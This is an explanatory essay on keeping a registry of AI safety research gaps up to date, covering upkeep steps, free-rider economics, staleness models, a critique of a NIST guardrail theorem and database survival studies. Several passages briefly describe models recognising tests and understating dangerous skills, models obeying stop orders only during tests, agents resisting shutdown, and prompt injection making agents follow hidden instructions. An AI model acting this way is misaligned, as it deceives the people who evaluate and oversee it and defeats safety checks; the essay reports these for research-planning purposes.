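# Keeping a shared registry of AI safety research gaps up to date

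## What a registry of AI safety gaps is and what upkeep involves

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they malfunction, or nobody can control them any longer. A registry of AI safety gaps is a public, structured list of what the field has not yet solved, tested or defended against, which someone has committed to keeping up to date. Each entry has an identifier, a description, a status and the date someone last checked that status. Upkeep is the recurring work of adding, checking, correcting and retiring entries. The maintainer is the person or organization that does this work, and the sponsor, often someone else, pays for it.

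A researcher can use such a list to choose a problem, and a funder can use it to find one that nobody is working on. Both rely on each entry's stated status being correct. An entry is stale when its stated status is no longer correct, and a stale entry can do more harm than a missing one because readers act on it.

### What a registry can record

An unsolved problem is a research question in AI safety with no accepted answer. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, describes one under the identifier MAIS-08. The problem is based on a video game in which an AI agent learned to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level. Both "move right" and "go to the coin" fit that training perfectly, but moving the coin showed that the agent had learned "move right". MAIS-08 uses a one-dimensional version of the game, with the coin in a random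 place in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The question is how likely a small neural network is, over its random starting weights, to follow "move right" where the two rules disagree. A theorem covers linear policies, but the question is open for two-layer networks of finite width at every value of ε, including zero.

An evaluation gap is a risk or capability for which no adequate test exists, or which existing tests no longer measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes one such gap, in which some models can work out that they are being tested and may then understate a dangerous skill. Tests for the skill exist, but a low score is no longer good evidence that the skill is absent.

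An attack class is a general way of making a system misbehave. Prompt injection, also on the Singapore agenda, is one example. The attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent carries them out. The CVE list, a long-running catalogue of numbered entries in computer security, covers individual flaws in particular products instead.

These entries close in different ways. A proof usually settles a mathematical question permanently. An evaluation gap can close when someone builds a test and reopen when models become too capable for it. An attack class may never close, since defences only make the attack harder or more expensive. A registry that offers only "open" and "solved" will therefore misdescribe many of its entries.

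### Surveys and directories

A survey paper describes a field as it stood when the paper was written. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared on 24 February 2026, lists the unresolved problems at each stage of risk management and names the actors best placed to deal with them. If someone solved one of those problems in March, nobody had a duty to update the paper, though Ziosi and colleagues announce an accompanying "living online repository". Yearly editions, such as Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, shorten the wait for updates, but readers still have to find the same problem in two documents and work out what changed.

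A living review is a literature review that its authors update on a stated schedule or whenever new evidence appears. It comes closer to a registry, but it is a single article, whereas a registry is made up of entries that anyone can cite, check or dispute separately.

Directories, unlike gap registries, list who is working on AI safety. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the successor to a 2023 map, sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories. A catalogue of risks, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, includes risks whether or not anyone has an answer to them. Directories are easier to keep accurate than gap registries. A maintainer can check that an organisation still exists by looking at its website or writing to it, but has to search everything anyone might have published on a problem to check that it is still unsolved.

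### Upkeep, followed through one entry

Suppose that in January someone reports a gap to a registry of AI safety problems, namely that no public test measures whether an AI agent hours into a long task stops when told to. The example is invented, but any maintainer would face the steps that follow. Most of the real cases below come from mathematics, because mathematicians run several actively maintained lists of unsolved problems. The best known is erdosproblems.com, where Thomas Bloom has since 2023 collected questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematics is also an easier case than AI safety, because a proof settles a question and a computer can often check the proof.

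Upkeep starts with intake, for which the maintainer needs a description of the gap, a reason to think it is real, and sources. Each submission stays in the backlog, the set of submissions not yet processed, until someone reads it. AI has made it very easy to add to the backlog. Levine recounts that in July 2026, one AI model wrote about 200 pages of open problems in a single night. A second model audited them, and the problems that passed became the initial contents of a public repository called MAIS. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom describes people posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

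Next the maintainer looks for duplicates. An older entry on agents that resist being switched off overlaps with the new gap, but an agent might also miss a stop order through inattention, so the maintainer keeps both entries and links them. A week later a second person submits the January gap in different words, and the maintainer merges the two submissions. Such decisions take time, and large collections sometimes skip them. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gathered 12,151 records of open problems from 62 collections and left repeats in to preserve each source's wording, so the number of distinct problems is unknown. For a smaller set of 200 problems, they treated equivalent forms, variants and direct corollaries as one family.

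To verify an entry, the maintainer looks for the test that supposedly does not exist. The maintainer finds one that covers stop orders in short chats, narrows the entry to tasks longer than an hour, and publishes it as EG-112, marked as open and last checked on 20 February. Such a search has no clear stopping point, so "open" is a weaker claim than it seems. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on Bloom's site meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts posted an AI solution to problem 333, which the site listed as open. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

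A "solved" label can also be wrong. The audit of the AI-written problems found a gap in the published 2019 proof of a theorem about when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. Andrew Critch, who wrote the proof, has since corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and other researchers have proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A registry that counted every published proof as settled would have listed the original as solved for seven years.

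The invented registry's policy is to check statuses every six months. In August the maintainer finds nothing new on EG-112 and changes only the date, which still shows that someone checked. Yao and colleagues date every status and separate "open" (50.7% of their records) from "unassessed" (46.0%), the label for records whose source states no current status. Their "open" means only that the source described the gap as open as of that date.

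The following February, the check turns up a new test of stop orders that covers agents that write code but not agents that browse the web. The maintainer has to decide whether the test closes the gap, and marks EG-112 "partly closed". Bloom faces the same sort of decision with Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which presents a set of especially hard Erdős problems, includes two that remain open after partial success. Researchers had settled two of the three parts of one, and only a variant of the other.

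Six months may be far too long between checks. According to Epoch AI's web page for the same set of problems, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all 68 were open in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. With checks every six months, a quarter of the list could have become out of date between two checks.

In April of the second year, the category "control" has grown too big to browse, so the maintainer splits it into "interruption" and "monitoring". The maintainer also splits EG-112 into EG-190, which covers coding agents and is closed, and EG-191, which covers web agents and is open. The old number now points to both. Reorganising makes the current list easier to use but harder to compare with last year's. The Singapore Consensus is also harder to compare across editions, because the 2025 edition grouped research into three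 broad areas and the 2026 edition added a fourth, societal resilience.

By October someone has built a test for web agents, and the maintainer retires EG-191. Its page stays up with a link to the test, and its number is never reused, since old papers may cite it. Yao and colleagues also don't reuse numbers. When they re-reviewed an earlier version of their 200 problems, they removed two, one because the literature already answered it and the other because its supposed solution failed, and moved four more from open to solved. They published a list of these changes. Versioning mostly requires such a list, along with numbered or dated releases so that a reader of a 2026 paper can find what the entry said in 2026.

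The last part of upkeep is notifying users. A funder about to pay for a web-agent stop test needs to know that one now exists. At a minimum, the page can state, as Epoch AI's does, that staff update the list by hand, when they last did so, and that later solutions may be missing. In December, a laboratory reports that its newest models recognise both stop tests and obey only during them, so the maintainer reopens EG-190 and EG-191 and notifies users.

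Little of this upkeep is clerical. Software can number releases and send notices, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether two gaps are the same or whether a partial test counts.

### Five forms of decay

A registry can close when its site goes offline or its maintainer announces that it is ending. Users then lose the list, but at least they know it is gone.

A registry can also stay online while its statuses gradually go out of date. This happens even on lists that people maintain. Quanta reports that in January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. Sawhney and Sellke write of "a non-trivial amount of futile effort" by mathematicians on problems whose answers were already in print.

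A registry's coverage can shrink even while every entry stays correct. If a registry holds half of its field's open questions and adds none, and the number of open questions grows by a fifth each year, it will hold about a quarter of them after four years. Checking the existing entries would not reveal the loss. Some kinds of question are also more likely to be left out than others. Arb Research concede that their review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write a paper about.

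Users may stop trusting a registry while most of it is still correct. After the embarrassment over problem 333, one of the two enthusiasts, having "fallen for this twice", asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder for problems marked open. The status field is of little use to someone who has to repeat the search anyway. Such users probably also stop sending corrections, so errors build up and the registry becomes unreliable.

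Finally, a registry can split into competing, incompatible registries. Yao and colleagues describe the existing lists of open problems as each tied to one community, one format and one notion of "open". A correction to one list does not reach the others, and a newcomer who finds the same question marked "open" in one list and "solved" in another cannot tell which maintainer checked it more recently.

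### The missing database

On 25 June 2026 Lloyd Rhodes-Brandon, who runs courses on AI governance, posted a list of project ideas on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people concerned about AI risk. The first was a "live, regularly-updated and highly visual database" of AI safety research questions, with the latest progress on each. Rhodes-Brandon reviewed the closest existing resources, including a list of lists, the AISafety.com map and a feed that uses AI to summarise and tag new work, and concluded that none links research questions to live progress. Rhodes-Brandon also proposes a companion database of how many people work on each intervention and for roughly how long, but worries that a public list of this kind could help people who are working against the AI safety community.

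One forum post with 12 points and four comments is weak evidence of demand, but it is not the only request. In *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* (2025), a grantmaker writing in a personal capacity asked for living reviews of which technical research agendas people are pursuing and what progress they have made. Levine's MAIS repository has since begun to fill part of the gap. It accepts new problems, corrections and solutions, and a separate project publishes computer-checked verdicts on some of the submitted solutions. But MAIS covers only the mathematical side of the field, and at a few months old it is too new to show whether people will keep maintaining it.

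Few registries of exactly this kind exist, so most of the evidence on how to maintain one comes from related areas: economic theory about shared goods, studies of how long scientific databases and reviews stay current, and the histories of security catalogues run by institutions and by volunteers. Audits of AI safety's own lists, trials of automated upkeep and proposals about who should do the work are more directly relevant, but they have a much shorter track record.

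## Why upkeep falls short: the theory

EG-112 is the invented entry on whether AI agents stop when told to. Researchers, funders and laboratories would all benefit if someone checked it every few months, but hardly any of them would gain enough to do it themselves. Economists call this the free rider problem. A free rider enjoys a shared good without helping to provide it.

### Who benefits from a check and who does the work

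Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, sort goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A doughnut is a private good, because its owner can easily keep it from others and only one person can eat it. Useful knowledge is a public good, because it is hard to keep from people and nobody uses it up. A registry that anyone can read is also a public good. A maintainer could charge for access, which would make it a club good like a journal subscription, but then fewer people would read it or send corrections.

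The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which people have a reason not to contribute. Each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, each person loses more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution, and one person's choice has little effect on what others do. A registry can easily meet all three. Suppose it has 1,000 entries that take an hour each to check, and that yearly checks would save each of 200 researchers ten hours a year. Together they would gain 2,000 hours from 1,000 hours of work. But a researcher who does an equal share spends five hours checking 0.5% of the entries, which saves that researcher about 0.5% of ten hours, or three minutes.

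As a result, the group may produce none of the good, as with the live database that Rhodes-Brandon could not find. Or a few people may produce it while everyone else free-rides, leaving less of it than the group would want, as when two tired volunteers maintain a registry for a thousand readers.

The incentives are worse for some entries than for others. Someone about to spend a year on a problem has a strong reason to find out whether it is still open, but much less reason to report the answer to the registry, especially if reporting takes more than a minute or two. Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot. A single large funder that used a registry to direct its grants might gain enough to pay for all the upkeep and let everyone else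 read it for free.

Academic credit adds to the problem because it rewards founding a registry more than maintaining one. A founder can publish a paper about the registry, collect citations and describe it in a grant application, but nobody cites the hour someone else spends confirming that an entry is still open and updating its date. Sponsors also have a reason to prefer new projects, since they can announce a launch. One would therefore expect many registries to start well and then decline as their founders move on. Finding out how often this happens requires the survival studies.

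Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify, is a well-documented example of the same problem. In *Roads and Bridges*, a report supported by the Ford Foundation, Eghbal (2016) found that volunteers do most of the work on public code that companies and governments depend on. They do it to build a reputation, out of a sense of obligation, or because they enjoy it. Developers increasingly use the code without helping to maintain it, and the few maintainers who earn a decent living from it call themselves lucky. According to the Ford Foundation's *Every day we rely on digital infrastructure built by volunteers*, thousands of critical projects are at risk of too little maintenance.

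Eghbal also argues that money alone will not solve the problem, because these projects depend on people more than on funds, and that sponsors should offer long-term support and work with existing communities instead of trying to control them. Money alone probably won't maintain a registry either, since a grant can pay for a specialist's time only if some specialist wants to do the work. Users often notice and complain when software breaks, but they are less likely to notice a stale registry entry because it looks exactly like a correct one.

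### How some groups sustain a shared resource

The best-known pessimistic account is the biologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968), in which herders who share a pasture each add cattle until they ruin it. Hess and Ostrom object that Hardin described a pasture with no rules, whose users hardly talk to each other and think only of their immediate interest. Hardin also considered only two remedies, private ownership and government control, but field studies of Californian groundwater, Nepalese irrigation and African community forests found many groups that managed a shared resource successfully without either.

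Reading a registry uses nothing up, but each submission takes time that the maintainer can't spend on another. Like a fishery, the maintainer's time is a common-pool resource, which is easy to exhaust and hard to keep people from using. Someone who submits 200 pages of AI-written problems without reading them is overusing it.

Ostrom, a political scientist, compared resource systems that had lasted with ones that had failed. Most of the lasting systems had eight general features that the failed ones lacked, but no particular set of rules was linked to success. The table applies the eight features to a registry.

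| Feature of lasting systems | What it could mean for a registry | Can a public registry have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Define who may edit and what counts as a gap | For editors, but not for readers |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Close proofs, tests and attack classes under different rules | Yes |
| Users help to change the rules | Let contributors revise categories and closing rules | Yes |
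| Outside authorities accept the group's rules | The sponsor leaves decisions on status to the maintainer | If the sponsor agrees |
| Members monitor each other | Publish every edit and check date | For edits, but not for free riding |
| Penalties start small and increase | Warn, then limit, then block people who flood the intake | For bad submissions, but not for free riding |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Name someone to decide contested statuses | Yes |
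| Several layers of organisation | Give each category its own specialists under common rules | If enough specialists join |

A registry can have most of these features for its contributors, but it cannot make its readers help maintain it. An irrigation group can see who skipped the canal cleaning and fine them or cut their water. If a registry cut off readers who never contribute, it would no longer be public. Good rules can protect willing maintainers from overload and quarrels, but they do not make other people willing to do the work. A funder that required its grantees to check a few entries a year could enforce this by withholding the next grant.

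The eight features came from studies of small, homogeneous systems, and Hess and Ostrom leave open whether the features apply to anything as large and complex as shared knowledge. A registry of AI safety gaps might be closer to those systems than most knowledge projects are, if each category has few enough specialists that they know one another, but nobody has shown that this is enough for the features to apply.

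### How a backlog grows

If submissions arrive at rate a and the maintainer processes them at a lower rate p, the backlog grows by a − p per unit of time. With 30 arriving and 20 processed each month, it grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year. A maintainer who takes submissions in order then needs six months to get to a new one. After another year, the wait is twelve months.

Catching up is also slow. If the maintainer finds help after the first year and starts processing 35 a month, only five of those reduce the backlog, so clearing it takes two years. The US government's National Vulnerability Database has had a large backlog of this kind.

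This model treats both rates as constant, but in practice both vary. Submissions come in bursts, so a queue can form even when the maintainer is fast enough on average. A burst of 200 would take this maintainer ten months to process. Some people stop submitting when the wait gets long, which slows the growth of the backlog, but the registry loses the gaps they would have reported. The maintainer can also raise p by checking each submission less carefully, which shrinks the backlog immediately but introduces errors that come to light much later.

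### How fast entries go stale

Suppose that entries go out of date at a constant rate h per year, and that the maintainer checks each one every T years. The chance that an entry is still correct t years after its last check is e^(−ht). The average of this over the T years between checks is (1 − e^(−hT))/(hT), so the average stale share is

1 − (1 − e^(−hT))/(hT)

Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this result in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* for search engines, whose stored copies of web pages go out of date when the originals change. They also give a formula for how long copies have been out of date.

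The table uses both for a registry of 1,000 entries that take an hour each to check, with an illustrative rate of h = 0.5 a year. At that rate an entry stays correct for two years on average, and 39% of entries go out of date within a year of a check.

| Time between checks | Average stale share | How long a stale entry has been wrong, on average | Hours of work a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 37% | 9 months | 500 |
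| One year | 21% | 4 months | 1,000 |
| One month | 2% | 10 days | 12,000 |

Checking entries every year instead of every two years takes 500 more hours a year and leaves about 155 fewer entries stale at any given time, or about three hours per stale entry avoided. Going from yearly to monthly checks takes another 11,000 hours a year and leaves about 193 fewer stale, or 57 hours per stale entry avoided. Monthly checks would occupy about seven people full time. When checks are frequent, the stale share is close to hT/2, where h is the rate at which entries go stale and T is the time between checks, so halving the stale share means doubling the work. Keeping 80% of entries correct requires checking each one about every eleven months.

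The order of checks matters too. If each entry gets one check, on average, in the time it typically takes to go out of date, checking in a fixed rotation leaves 37% of entries stale, while checking at random leaves 50% stale. Cho and Garcia-Molina treat checks prompted by users' requests as random, so a maintainer who checks an entry only when someone asks about it keeps fewer entries up to date for the same hours of work.

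Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when some items change faster than others, checking them in proportion to how fast they change always leaves more of them stale than checking all of them equally often. In one of their examples, five items change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and there is time for five checks a day in total. The best schedule checks each of the first four items between 1.14 and 1.36 times a day and never checks the fastest. An entry that changes very often is soon wrong again after a check, so checking other entries does more good.

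That result holds only if every item matters equally and the aim is to keep as many as possible correct. If the aim is to shorten how long items stay wrong, the best schedule in the same example checks the faster-changing items slightly more often. In AI safety, the fastest-changing entries may well be the ones people most want to read. A maintainer who cannot keep up with them could mark them as untracked and link to a more current source, so that readers know not to rely on the listed status.

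The assumption of a constant rate fits web pages reasonably well. Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 sites every day for four months in 1999, and among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the model. Research problems are different because many solutions can arrive at once. The hard Erdős problems fell in autumn 2026 at a pace that corresponds to at least 1.2 a year, and at that rate yearly checks would leave about 42% of entries stale. Many of those solutions came in one big release, which need not change the long-run average but can leave a registry that was up to date one day badly out of date the next. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016), in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, worked out averages for sources that do not change at a constant rate, but a maintainer would still need to know what pattern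 the solutions follow.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a change. That is reasonable for a web page, which the search engine downloads again, but a search for a published solution can miss it. If each check catches a change only four times in five, yearly checks leave 28% of entries stale instead of 21%. Even 28% is optimistic, because the calculation treats each miss as independent. If a search misses a solution because it uses unfamiliar terms or appears in an obscure 1977 paper, the next search is likely to miss it too.

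In other ways, the maintainer's task can be easier than the model implies. Solved mathematical problems rarely need another check. If an evaluation gap closes and reopens between two checks, its entry is correct at the second check, although the formula counts it as stale. The model also assumes that only the maintainer looks for changes. If authors reported their own solutions, many entries could be correct within days with little effort, but that brings back the free rider problem.

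Maintainers also have to split their hours between new submissions and old entries. In a hypothetical registry of 1,000 entries, a maintainer with 1,000 hours a year for checks can check each entry once a year. If the registry grows to 2,000 entries, the same hours allow a check of each entry only every two years, and the stale share rises from 21% to 37%. If the maintainer also takes hours from checking to clear the backlog of submissions, the share rises further.

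### NIST's incompleteness result

A more basic worry about attack classes is that the list might be impossible to finish. On 9 June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful content, and an adversarial prompt is an input designed to get past them. The theorem in the underlying paper is much narrower than the announcement.

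Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with an ideal chatbot that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy determines which prompts the chatbot blocks. Vassilev argues that the number of blocked prompts is infinite, because if there were a longest one, adding a harmless sentence to it would produce a longer prompt that should also be blocked. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the program can verify a proof of it. The main theorem is that for any checker, some true statement related to the policy has no proof that the checker will accept.

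The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement must be true for infinitely many of them.

Suppose the checker could verify a proof of such a statement. Someone could then write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof, and then outputs the prompt in that proof. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. But no program that short can output that prompt. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never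 accept such a proof.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and the policy already blocks that prompt. A policy that blocks every prompt would make a chatbot useless, but it is a counterexample. It meets the theorem's conditions, so there are unprovable truths about the prompts it blocks, yet no prompt evades it.

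Another theorem in the paper covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle someone could test them all, although Vassilev points out that Earth lacks the resources. The proof is weak in one of its two cases, where the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of the statement, even though the theorem requires the statement to be true. Limits of this kind also concern the worst case. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved a related theorem about programs and found in simulations that the trouble comes from specially constructed programs, not typical ones.

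Even if some prompt could defeat every set of guardrails, a list of attack classes might still be complete, because one class can contain infinitely many prompts. NIST's own taxonomy of attacks, which Vassilev co-wrote, has a single class for misuse violations, NISTAML.018, and all the prompts in question belong to it. But a defender learns very little from a class that broad. Narrower classes are more useful, such as disguising a request as poetry, spelling out a forbidden word in pictures made of keyboard characters, or escalating gradually over a long conversation. Whether people will keep inventing new narrow classes is an empirical question on which the theorem has no bearing. The theorem also does not give a value for h.

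Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the proof. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds, so that new attacks take more resources than attackers have. Experience supports this advice better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which most individual attacks on AI agents failed, but people who kept trying got nearly every agent to break its rules.

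The announcement also includes a warning that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another company's system soon after. So for attack classes, how long an entry stays wrong may matter more than the share of entries that are wrong. Under the assumptions used earlier, yearly checks would leave a stale entry wrong for four months on average, long enough for an attack to spread.

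## How long databases and reviews stay current: survival studies

Theory predicts that many registries start well and decline once their founders move on, but not how many or how soon. Most data on this come from biology, where public databases are older than the web, and from medicine, where researchers have reviewed clinical trials for decades.

### How long databases last

Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015), in *Longevity of Biological Databases*, looked at what became of 326 biological databases over 18 years. Over 60% died and another 14% became archives that nobody updated, leaving about a quarter still active. If the rate of loss is constant, half of the active databases are lost every nine years.

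Imker (2018), in *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases*, took a larger sample from *Nucleic Acids Research*, which devotes an issue each year to descriptions of databases. The issues from 1991 to 2016 described 1,727 databases. Over the winter of 2016–17, Imker tried the published web addresses by hand and counted a database as available if at least one address still led to it. Among databases that first appeared in 2001 or later, the share still available fell by about 3.8 percentage points for each year of age. Among older databases, the share levelled off at around 40%, or 105 databases.

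Imker sees two possible explanations for the plateau. Some databases may find permanent support, so that the number of old ones keeps growing. Or biology may be able to support only about 100 old databases at a time, and each new one that lasts would replace an old one. The journal was adding 104 new databases a year, so under the second explanation most would eventually have to close.

Imker tested each database only once. Friedrichs and Königs have repeatedly checked databases from the same journal's catalogue since 2022 (*NAR db status Version 2 and miRNAverse*, 2025). Between 2023 and January 2025, the number unavailable rose from 466 of 2,025 (23%) to 587 of 2,082 (28%).

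These rates are probably too favourable for an AI safety registry. The journal selects databases it expects to last, and in 2009 its editors warned that senior researchers who neglected a database would be barred from publishing new ones in the annual issue. Imker thinks this pressure works, but the maintainers of a registry with no journal behind it would not face it.

Databases run by a research community with no state body behind them may be a closer match. Dowding, Dunne and colleagues (2026), in *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases*, traced 118 of these in palaeontology and related earth sciences. Nearly half became inactive within five years, and fewer than 15% lasted ten. The paper's abstract gives a milder figure, that about 85% lasted less than 15 years. Part of the difference from molecular biology arises because Dowding and colleagues date the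 end of a database by its last update or publication, so a database can count as dead while its website still loads.

### Why databases close

Losses in the palaeontology sample peaked when databases were 5, 15 and 25 years old, and large research grants commonly last five years. The timing alone doesn't show that expiring grants caused the losses, but owners also often cite funding when they explain a closure.

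In *Disappearing repositories*, Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023) used re3data, a registry of research data repositories, to collect explanations for why repositories closed. Of the 3,069 repositories in re3data, 191 had closed by January 2023. They found no reason for 120 of these closures, even in archived copies of the websites. The other 71 included 37 repositories that closed because the host organisation reorganised or considered the job done, and 27 that closed because funding ended. Technical trouble contributed to five closures, hacking to two and obsolete data to one.

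Among the 158 closed repositories with known dates, the median age at closure was 12 years. This is not a life expectancy, because it leaves out the 94% of repositories that were still open, some of which had already run for decades.

Reorganisation was a more common reason than lack of money. This fits Attwood and colleagues' finding that most of the databases that lasted were important to their institution's main work and had core institutional support. A registry that is a side project for its host could be dropped in a reorganisation even if the host has plenty of money.

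Heavily cited databases are also more likely to survive. Imker ranked databases by how often other papers cited them and found that 80% of those in the top quarter were still available, against 44% in the bottom quarter. Usefulness may keep a database running, but a database that runs longer also has more time to collect citations. Popularity does not guarantee funding. KEGG, a database of genes and biological pathways with 16,832 citations, is among several that had to turn to subscriptions or donations. Citations take years to build up, and over 90% of the providers in an earlier survey had less than three years of funding secured. A new registry will therefore probably have to ask for more money before it can show that people use it.

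When a repository closes, its data are often lost. Owners of 84 of the 191 closed repositories named another repository that had taken over the data, though in three cases that successor later closed too. Owners of 23 kept limited access to the data. Strecker and colleagues found neither arrangement for 90. One of the closed repositories had been certified for trustworthy preservation five years before it closed.

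Keeping copies of a database elsewhere offers some protection against losing it. A single expert maintained the Neptune database of marine microfossils, which had funding in only 16 of the years since 1990. A cyberattack on Berlin's natural history museum cut off access to it, and according to Dowding and colleagues, copies that other people had stored elsewhere are helping to restore it. A registry of AI safety gaps is mostly text, so anyone could easily keep a copy. Someone would still have to check whether the entries are current, because a copy only preserves them as they were.

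### Online is not the same as current

*Towards a catalogue of biodiversity databases* tried the links to 600 databases on an index run by TDWG, a standards body for biodiversity data, and found that 266 were accessible and held relevant information. 139 of these were up to date in 2017. The table lists these figures alongside those from Attwood and colleagues and from Friedrichs and Königs.

| Databases | Still available | Still updated |
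|---|---|---|
| 326 biological databases after 18 years | Under 40% | About 25% |
| 600 biodiversity databases on one index | 44% | 23% |
| 2,082 molecular biology databases in 2025 | 65% | About 33% within three years |

In each row, much of what is still online shows no recent update. The true share of neglected databases may be smaller, because some owners update without announcing it. Imker found an update date on the websites of only 434 of 816 available databases that had appeared by 2012.

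An update date is also weak evidence that the contents are correct. Imker counted any dated change as an update, including a new tutorial or a server upgrade. None of these studies sampled entries and checked whether each was still true. For a gap registry, this would mean picking perhaps 100 "open" entries at random and searching for a solution to each.

Survivors are also easier to find than failures, which makes survival look better than it is. The journal removes dead databases from its online list every year. *The 2023 Nucleic Acids Research Database Issue* (2023) records 92 additions and 96 removals, leaving 1,764 databases. Anyone who tested only those 1,764 would conclude that databases hardly ever die. Imker avoided this bias by starting from old articles, and could not match 322 of the 1,727 databases to the list. The re3data registry keeps closed repositories on record, but it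 only started in 2012 and probably missed many earlier closures. A web search for AI safety registries today would have the same bias, because those that vanished without a paper or an archived page are hard to find.

The catalogue that Friedrichs and Königs run is itself a well-kept registry. Two curators check most of its 2,082 entries about three times a year, and entries had last been checked 79 days earlier on average. The curators aim to check 20 to 40 entries per working day, so three rounds take 156 to 312 working days a year. Each check is quick because it consists mainly of opening a website and looking for a date. Checking a research gap would take longer, so two people could not keep a gap registry of that size equally current.

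### How long a medical review stays correct

Studies of medical reviews come closer to measuring whether the contents are still true. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a stated method and often pools their results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) searched for newer evidence that would change the conclusions of 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005. They counted a review as due for an update if a main result gained or lost statistical significance, the size of an effect changed by at least half, or the newer evidence included other important findings for doctors, such as a newly discovered harm.

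Of the 100 reviews, 57 became due for an update, and the median time until a review needed one was 5.5 years. For 23% it took less than two years, and 7% were already out of date when published. Much of this early obsolescence comes from the delay between searching for studies and publishing the review. Within a year of publication, 15% were due for an update, compared with only 4% within a year of the end of the search. For readers of a registry, the date someone last searched for a solution is therefore more informative than the date the entry went online.

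Reviews of heart and circulatory medicine needed updating at 2.7 times the rate of reviews on other subjects. For fields that publish heavily, *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years before a review needs updating. It also describes an update to a review of animal research on nerve pain that found 11,000 new publications to screen after three years.

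In the staleness formula, a median of 5.5 years corresponds to a rate of about 0.13 a year, and a median of three years to about 0.23. The worked example for a registry used 0.5. These rates are not directly comparable, because a review goes out of date when any one of its main findings changes, whereas a registry entry usually covers a single question. A typical result inside a review therefore probably lasts longer than the review does.

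Authors update reviews much less often than this evidence would justify. In *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed 8,477 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. Cochrane strongly encourages updating, but authors had never updated 64.3% of the reviews. Among the updated reviews, the median interval between versions was almost five years.

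Many of the reviews without an update may still be correct. Some were only a year or two old when Li and colleagues counted them, and on some questions no new trials had appeared. Cochrane does not routinely record that a question is settled, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review's authors have finished with it or abandoned it. A registry could avoid this with a status such as "closed, no further checks planned".

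Updates are also slow when new evidence appears. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, identified 15 updated Cochrane reviews for which a relevant new trial had come out within a year of publication. The median time to update was 25 months. The sample is very small and excludes reviews that were never updated.

### The living review method

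Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review in 2014 because study results were taking between 2.5 and 6.5 years to reach a published review (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026, *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*). A series of papers in 2017 worked out the method in more detail, including how to divide the work between people and software.

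The team keeps searching after publication, often every month, and screens whatever is new. It also decides in advance what will trigger an update. Cochrane's guidance allows the team to update either at a fixed interval or when new evidence is likely to affect the conclusions. Between updates, the team should tell readers whether it has found anything.

*Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis* describes a plan for a living review of a new type of drug, including what would trigger an update. The team will look at the new evidence every three months but will update the review only if the evidence would make a substantial difference, for example by reversing an effect or making an estimate much more precise. Otherwise it will spend the time on other living reviews. After an update that warrants a meeting to weigh all the evidence together, the team will consider whether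 it has answered the question well enough to stop.

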